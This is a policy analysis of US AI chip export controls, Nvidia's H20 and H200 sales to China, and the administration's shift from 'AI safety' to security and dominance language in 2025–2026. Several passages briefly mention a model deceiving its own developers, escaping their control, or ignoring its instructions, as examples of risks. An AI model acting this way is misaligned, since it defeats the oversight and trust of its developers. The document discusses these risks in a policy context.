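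In July the administration told Nvidia that it could sell the H20 to China again, three months after stopping sales, as Becher notes in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to sell China Nvidia's fourth-best chip and get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Beijing summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October, so the government's share would have been tiny.

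The AI export order Trump signed on July 23 at the summit the Forum co-hosted was closer to what Huang had asked for in April. It directed the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, with help from federal loans and diplomacy. Anthropic welcomed much of the AI Action Plan, published the same day, but still called for strict export controls in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*.

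In December 2025 Trump went further and said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China if the government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls the H200 Nvidia's second-best AI chip. Five months before Trump's announcement, Lutnick had ranked the H20 fourth. On the day of the announcement, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network accused of smuggling $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

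In January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 with case-by-case review. Among other conditions, Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The testing also allowed Trump to put a 25% tariff on the chips, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but chips that come from Taiwan for testing are imports. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, warned that China's demand for the chips was uncertain. By February 24, Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

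### Helberg's coalition

Jacob Helberg, who co-founded the Forum, took office at the State Department in October 2025 after the Senate confirmed him. In December he launched Pax Silica, an agreement among friendly countries to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign, and India joined in February 2026.

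The project addressed a worry that came up throughout the Forum's sessions, about rare earths and other Chinese supplies. It also offers an answer to one objection to spreading American chips, since partners who share the supply chain have more reason to protect it. But signing the declaration did not make a country a trusted buyer. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Singapore, a signatory, on a list of five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on.

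### The rule of November 2026

That list is part of a rule that BIS put into force on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the user's parent company is American. They also need one to send the chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

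The rule also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, 18 months after BIS had stopped enforcing it. The administration had considered a broader replacement. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change* describes a draft that would have covered shipments to every country, with a simpler process for up to 1,000 chips. The November rule instead targets likely smuggling routes and rented computing power, and sets no national caps. It has also hurt American business, with SemiAnalysis counting $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that customers had delayed or cancelled since the rule came out.

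BIS said in a press release (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not usually credit other departments for their rules, so this suggests that Lutnick's department did not lead the work.

### Huang before the Senate

In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips, was helping Chinese companies get around American export controls.

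On December 3, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia's advanced chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls, and his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) says he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips or that Alice Huang was a spy. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia.

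His position on exports had changed less than his position on smuggling. The statement still says the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology. It adds that the US should get the best chips first and have more of them than any other country. That is closer to Anthropic's view than anything he told journalists in April 2025. He also conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

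Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to justify sales to China (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). House committees that had questioned him in private two days earlier counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" (PBS News, *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall*, 2026). The Senate committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

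### Who got what they wanted

Within eight months of the Forum, Huang got most of what he had asked for. The administration dropped the diffusion rule, set up a federal programme for AI exports and reopened the Chinese market to chips better than the H20. But Beijing's resistance then denied his company much of the revenue, and the smuggling that the company had played down helped bring the controls back.

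The national caps Anthropic had supported were dropped, and the H20 restriction it had applauded lasted three months. The November 2026 rule met some of its other requests, for action on transit countries and on remote access from China. Senator Mike Rounds, who shared a stage with Clark, had a different priority. He and Warren wrote to the secretaries of state and commerce, asking that any replacement rule keep incentives for companies to train their most advanced models mostly in the United States. The November rule sets no such requirement.

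Representative John Moolenaar objected to the H20 decision in July 2025, without success. Senator Jim Banks has come closer to restricting the administration. His AI OVERWATCH Act would impose a two-year ban on selling China chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, and would let Congress block later licences. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 2 in January 2026 (Introl's *The H200 Paradox*). In July, Banks got the measure into the Senate's annual defence bill (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026).

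In November, the former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt urged Congress to pass the defence bill without its chip provisions, which he said would harm the American industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026). A year earlier, Congress had similarly left out another of Banks's proposals, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones.

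## Safety, security and dominance: how far the framing changed

Leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic supported much of the administration's vision at the Forum, Renbarger reported, "even if it no longer includes lip-service to AI safety concerns" that their companies had once put first. Speakers preferred other terms to "AI safety", the effort to prevent serious harm from accidents, misuse or loss of human control, but the government kept testing AI models for several of the same dangers. It stopped requiring developers to report their own test results, which was a bigger change than the new wording.

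### A test that fits two words

A laboratory might test whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon by giving some volunteers the model and others only a search engine, then comparing the plans each group produces. This is a safety test because it looks for harm from misuse, and it is equally a security test because AI security includes protecting the country from hostile uses of AI.

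Other problems concern only safety or only security. A model that deceives its own developers is a safety problem even if nobody meant any harm, while the theft of a well-behaved model for a foreign government is a security problem. AI dominance, the administration's aim that the United States lead the world in AI and its adoption, can conflict with both. Even if the volunteers with the model did alarmingly well, an official who cared most about dominance might want to release it before a Chinese company released something similar.

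An official can stop talking about safety and still test whether AI models could help someone make a bioweapon. Research on models that misbehave without an adversary directing them is easier to drop.

### Rounds, Clark and Mhatre on speed and controls

The language of dominance was common on April 30. Joshua Kushner's session was titled "Digital Dominion", as Black notes, and Doug Burgum and Senator Bill Hagerty both spoke about energy dominance. The session closest to AI safety featured Senator Mike Rounds and Jack Clark of Anthropic, with the investor Ravi Mhatre as moderator. Helberg and colleagues describe its subject as the balance between faster innovation and "necessary controls to maintain US technological leadership against China", a description that presents even the controls as a way to stay ahead of China.

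Their timestamps show how the three men divided their time after the introductions.

| Topic | Minutes |
|---|---|
| The current state of AI | 1:39 |
| Rounds on government and companies working together | 2:44 |
| Speed of innovation against security controls | 2:24 |
| China's abilities and DeepSeek | 4:43 |
| Rounds on China's determination to draw level | 2:28 |
| Export controls and open-source models | 2:52 |
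| Rounds on health care and cancer research | 2:06 |
| Clark on faster scientific discovery | 1:53 |
| When AI will write code and do AI research | 0:59 |
| Priorities, including energy and security measures | 2:28 |

Discussion of China took up more than seven minutes, compared with one minute for AI that does AI research. Many safety researchers would have reversed those proportions, because a system that helps build its successors could improve faster than people can check it.

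Clark thought safety could not wait. Eight weeks after the Forum, Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that winning the race was "necessary but not sufficient" and that "we have to get safety right". The committee's chair, John Moolenaar, had also spoken at the Forum. Safety questions were easier to raise in Washington when the model was Chinese. In written answers after the hearing, Clark (2025) responded to a question about the missing safeguards in DeepSeek's R1 by describing how Anthropic had examined the model's national-security capabilities.

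In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger Zvi complained that most of the hearing was rhetoric about democracy and authoritarianism. He also heard "some excellent questions" and thought members were becoming aware of the issues that would come with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people.

The Forum's session on humanoid robots spent about three minutes on safety regulations and worker training. A warehouse robot can injure the person next to it, so the discussion was probably closer to ordinary workplace safety. Senator Jack Reed's panel discussed privacy and the data that self-driving cars collect.

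### The same argument a year earlier

Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, moderated the main AI panel at the 2024 Forum, held during Joe Biden's presidency. The panelists were Clark, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI, and Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who runs an investment fund. Booker said early on that he was almost tired of "fear predictions" about AGI, according to the transcript in Cognitive Revolution's *Implications of AI on the Global Balance of Power*.

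One panellist replied that there was some truth in the fear. He praised the AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain, and those that Japan and South Korea were starting, for giving the discussion a scientific basis. The transcript credits Ng with this answer, but it sounds much more like Clark. Ng was more hostile to regulation. He said that making AI developers guarantee their models was like asking a solar-panel maker to promise that its electricity would be safe in every appliance. He wanted rules for uses such as self-driving cars and medical devices. He also complained that the supposed danger kept changing, from AI takeover to bioweapons to cyberattacks.

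Booker then asked what Congress should regulate. Clark wanted tests to keep companies from unwittingly releasing something that a terrorist could use, but thought existing laws and agencies could mostly handle the rest. When Booker pressed him for a bill, Clark asked for faster use of AI in government and a system for measuring whether it worked. "I think the greatest risk is us not using it," he said. Wang had just said much the same about the Pentagon. Booker said he had expected a proposal "that would create parameters".

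The preference for speed was therefore neither new in 2025 nor limited to Republicans. After the 2024 event, Responsible Statecraft concluded that a growing part of Silicon Valley wanted to free AI from "most if not all oversight" and that Congress was happy to help. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, said the panel left him uneasy because so much of it was about beating other countries. The organisers' descriptions of the two editions, in *Hill and Valley Forum 2025*, mention industrial power and competition but not safety. The difference between the two years was in the government. In 2024 a panellist could answer public fears by pointing to a federal safety institute, but that institute was renamed less than five weeks after the 2025 Forum met.

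### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance had already announced the change at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. According to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, he said he was there to discuss "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, which an earlier summit had been named after. The Washington Times (2025) reported him saying that the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety".

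The law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists four priorities from the speech: American technology as the global standard, no excessive regulation, no ideological bias in AI, and growth that benefits workers. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes Vance as saying he did not mean that all concerns about safety "go out the window". That line got less attention than his remark about hand-wringing, but what the administration did next was fairly consistent with it.

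### A new name for the AI Safety Institute

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security," he said in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He promised that CAISI would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards".

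The duties listed in the same statement changed much less than the name. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with AI companies, as the old institute had, and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick also wanted CAISI to evaluate foreign models for hidden backdoors and defend American companies against "burdensome" rules abroad.

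Carvao (2025) read the renaming as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. The day after the announcement, Carvao (2025) had also pointed out the contradiction in promising security standards while saying they would no longer limit innovators. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, takes the more reassuring view that the institute's core mission continued.

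The bioweapons test remained in place, so MacKenzie is right about the work that overlaps with security, but Carvao has the better case on everything else. The word "demonstrable" matters because it is hard to demonstrate in advance that a future model will escape its developers' control.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House launched its AI Action Plan on July 23 at an event that the Forum held with *All-In*, a podcast by four technology investors. One of them, David Sacks, was Trump's AI adviser and helped produce the plan. Goldman (2025) describes patriotic music and videos of giant data centres in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*. The Forum's three founders shared the stage with Sacks and his co-hosts. Sacks said the consequences of losing the AI race were "unthinkable", and Vance warned against regulating "ourselves to death".

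The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) aims for "global dominance". Of its 30 section headings, five contain "security" in some form, as in "biosecurity", and none contains "safety". Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had the words "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in its title. Comparing headings with a title is a crude measure of the shift in official vocabulary.

Its deregulatory parts cover more than AI safety rules:

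- Every federal agency was to look for regulations and guidance that held AI back, and to revise or repeal them.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to review investigations begun under Biden, and to seek changes to past orders and settlements that unduly burdened AI.
- Agencies were to consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to give it AI-related money.
- The government was to buy large language models only from developers who kept them free of "top-down ideological bias".

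The White House also wanted references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change removed from the government's guide to managing AI risks. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that the guide does not specifically mention misinformation.

Yet the plan also contains much of what safety researchers had been asking for. It acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", in a passage quoted by Insurance Journal's *'AI Action Plan' Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025). To address this, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA was to run a programme on interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping it within limits) and robustness (making it reliable in unfamiliar conditions). CAISI was to work with developers to test American models for cyber,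 chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Other sections cover better testing methods and responses to AI incidents.

The biosecurity section has the firmest requirement. Institutions with federal research funding would have to order synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen for dangerous sequences and customers, and the government would enforce the rule. Screening would make the final steps of building a biological weapon harder, regardless of what information a user got from a model. But the rule would apply to laboratories and their suppliers, and cooperation with CAISI would remain voluntary for AI developers.

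In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) put the section on frontier-model testing first among the parts that deserved praise. Insurance Journal objected that the plan ignores AGI and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This is a serious gap because, although the control research could help with such systems, the plan has no instructions for officials if a company is about to build one.

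Renbarger was therefore right about the language but too pessimistic about what it implied for policy. Still, with Biden's reporting requirement gone, CAISI had to rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

### Overriding the states

The funding condition was also a second attempt to limit state AI regulation, after Congress had just rejected the first. House Republicans had put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulations into a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove it. CSET noted that the plan's condition closely resembled the failed ban. The White House promised not to interfere with "prudent laws" that were not unduly restrictive, but did not explain how agencies should identify them.

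Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants more safeguards on AI, liked the plan's investment in interpretability but warned that the condition could alienate Republicans who value state autonomy. In December 2025 Trump went further and directed the Justice Department, by executive order, to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In January 2026 Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued for a federal framework in place of state-by-state rules, according to a summary of All-In's *Inside America's AI Strategy* (2026).

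Overriding state AI laws before Congress has agreed on a federal law would leave many areas without rules, though the cost of following fifty sets of rules is a reasonable concern. An executive order also cannot repeal a state law. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). State laws have restored some of the disclosure that Trump ended at the federal level.

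### The case against talking about safety

No official set out the administration's case in one place, but Lutnick, Vance and Sacks each supplied a part of it:

1. Officials have used safety and security as excuses for censorship.
2. Heavy regulation protects established companies from new competitors.
3. Some companies that warn about AI would profit from such regulation.
4. Restricting AI now would give up enormous benefits in medicine, jobs and defence.
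5. The government should therefore test for specific dangers and otherwise leave developers alone.

Lutnick gave no example of the censorship. The administration's own purchasing rule requires officials to judge whether a model's answers are ideologically biased, which is hard to reconcile with opposing government interference in speech.

Vance's stronger argument, which he made in Paris, is that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* quotes the passage with approval. A large company can afford lawyers and testers that a start-up cannot. But Biden's reporting rule applied only to the most powerful models, which few start-ups could afford to train, so the argument works better against broad rules on every use of AI.

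In October 2025, Sacks directed the third claim at Clark, accusing him of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the idea that safety is just a commercial tactic "a convenient line". Anthropic does have commercial interests, as its position on chips showed, but they are not evidence of whether a model would help to make a weapon. Lutnick's own department thought that danger was worth testing for.

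Anthropic's chief executive tried to ease tensions in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), saying he strongly agreed with Vance's recent comments, particularly on making the most of AI that helps people.

### The 2026 Forum

The truce did not last, and by the end of February 2026 the administration had decided to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, according to an interview with Amodei transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). The government treated the company's safety limits themselves as a security problem. Amodei wanted Congress to set the limits instead.

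The Forum met again on March 24, in the auditorium where the White House had launched the AI Action Plan. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Shows Off Dimon and Ties to Trump* (2026) noted growing public concern about AI's effect on the economy and its use in the war with Iran. In *Welcome to the war party*, Dwoskin (2026) found venture capitalists eager for a share of the administration's military spending.

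Munis (2026) reports in *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* that China still came up in nearly every session. House Speaker Mike Johnson asked executives to accept "some minor constraints", by which he meant keeping chips, data centres and other infrastructure out of the hands of America's adversaries, rather than making AI safer. Palantir's Shyam Sankar called gloom about mass unemployment a "pathology" and said AI companies were obsessed with AGI. Anduril co-founder Trae Stephens was more balanced. He opposed both overregulation and a "blank check" for Silicon Valley, and complained that the government was not "legislating much of anything at all".

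### Washington restricts a model

Anthropic chose to hold back Claude Mythos Preview in April, two weeks after the Forum, without the government requiring it to. But by June, the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to one of its models. Chris McGuire, a guest on the podcast ChinaTalk, described it as an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department require a single company to get an export licence without writing a general rule. The restrictions could also cover foreign nationals inside the United States, since export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export.

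McGuire noted that the administration was still not enforcing the Biden-era controls on exporting models. It had, however, introduced its own controls with a narrower purpose. Export restrictions can keep a dangerous model from a foreign spy, but they do not stop an American criminal from using one or a model from ignoring its instructions, and they require no safety tests. CAISI published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring and Kimi K3 in the summer. These mostly measured how far China had caught up and how well its models could hack.

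### Public anger and the midterms

On Washington Week with The Atlantic in September 2026, a journalist said that Trump's position on AI was "out of line with where people are". The journalist had found that Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, agreed with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders that anger about AI was ideal material for populists.

In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). CAISI was not set up to test for any of these. Transformer's analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), concluded that AI had decided few races outside some local contests, but that campaign groups favouring safety rules did well and the industry's groups did poorly. According to the analysis, strong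 AI legislation was much more likely in the new Congress, though a bill would still need Trump's signature.
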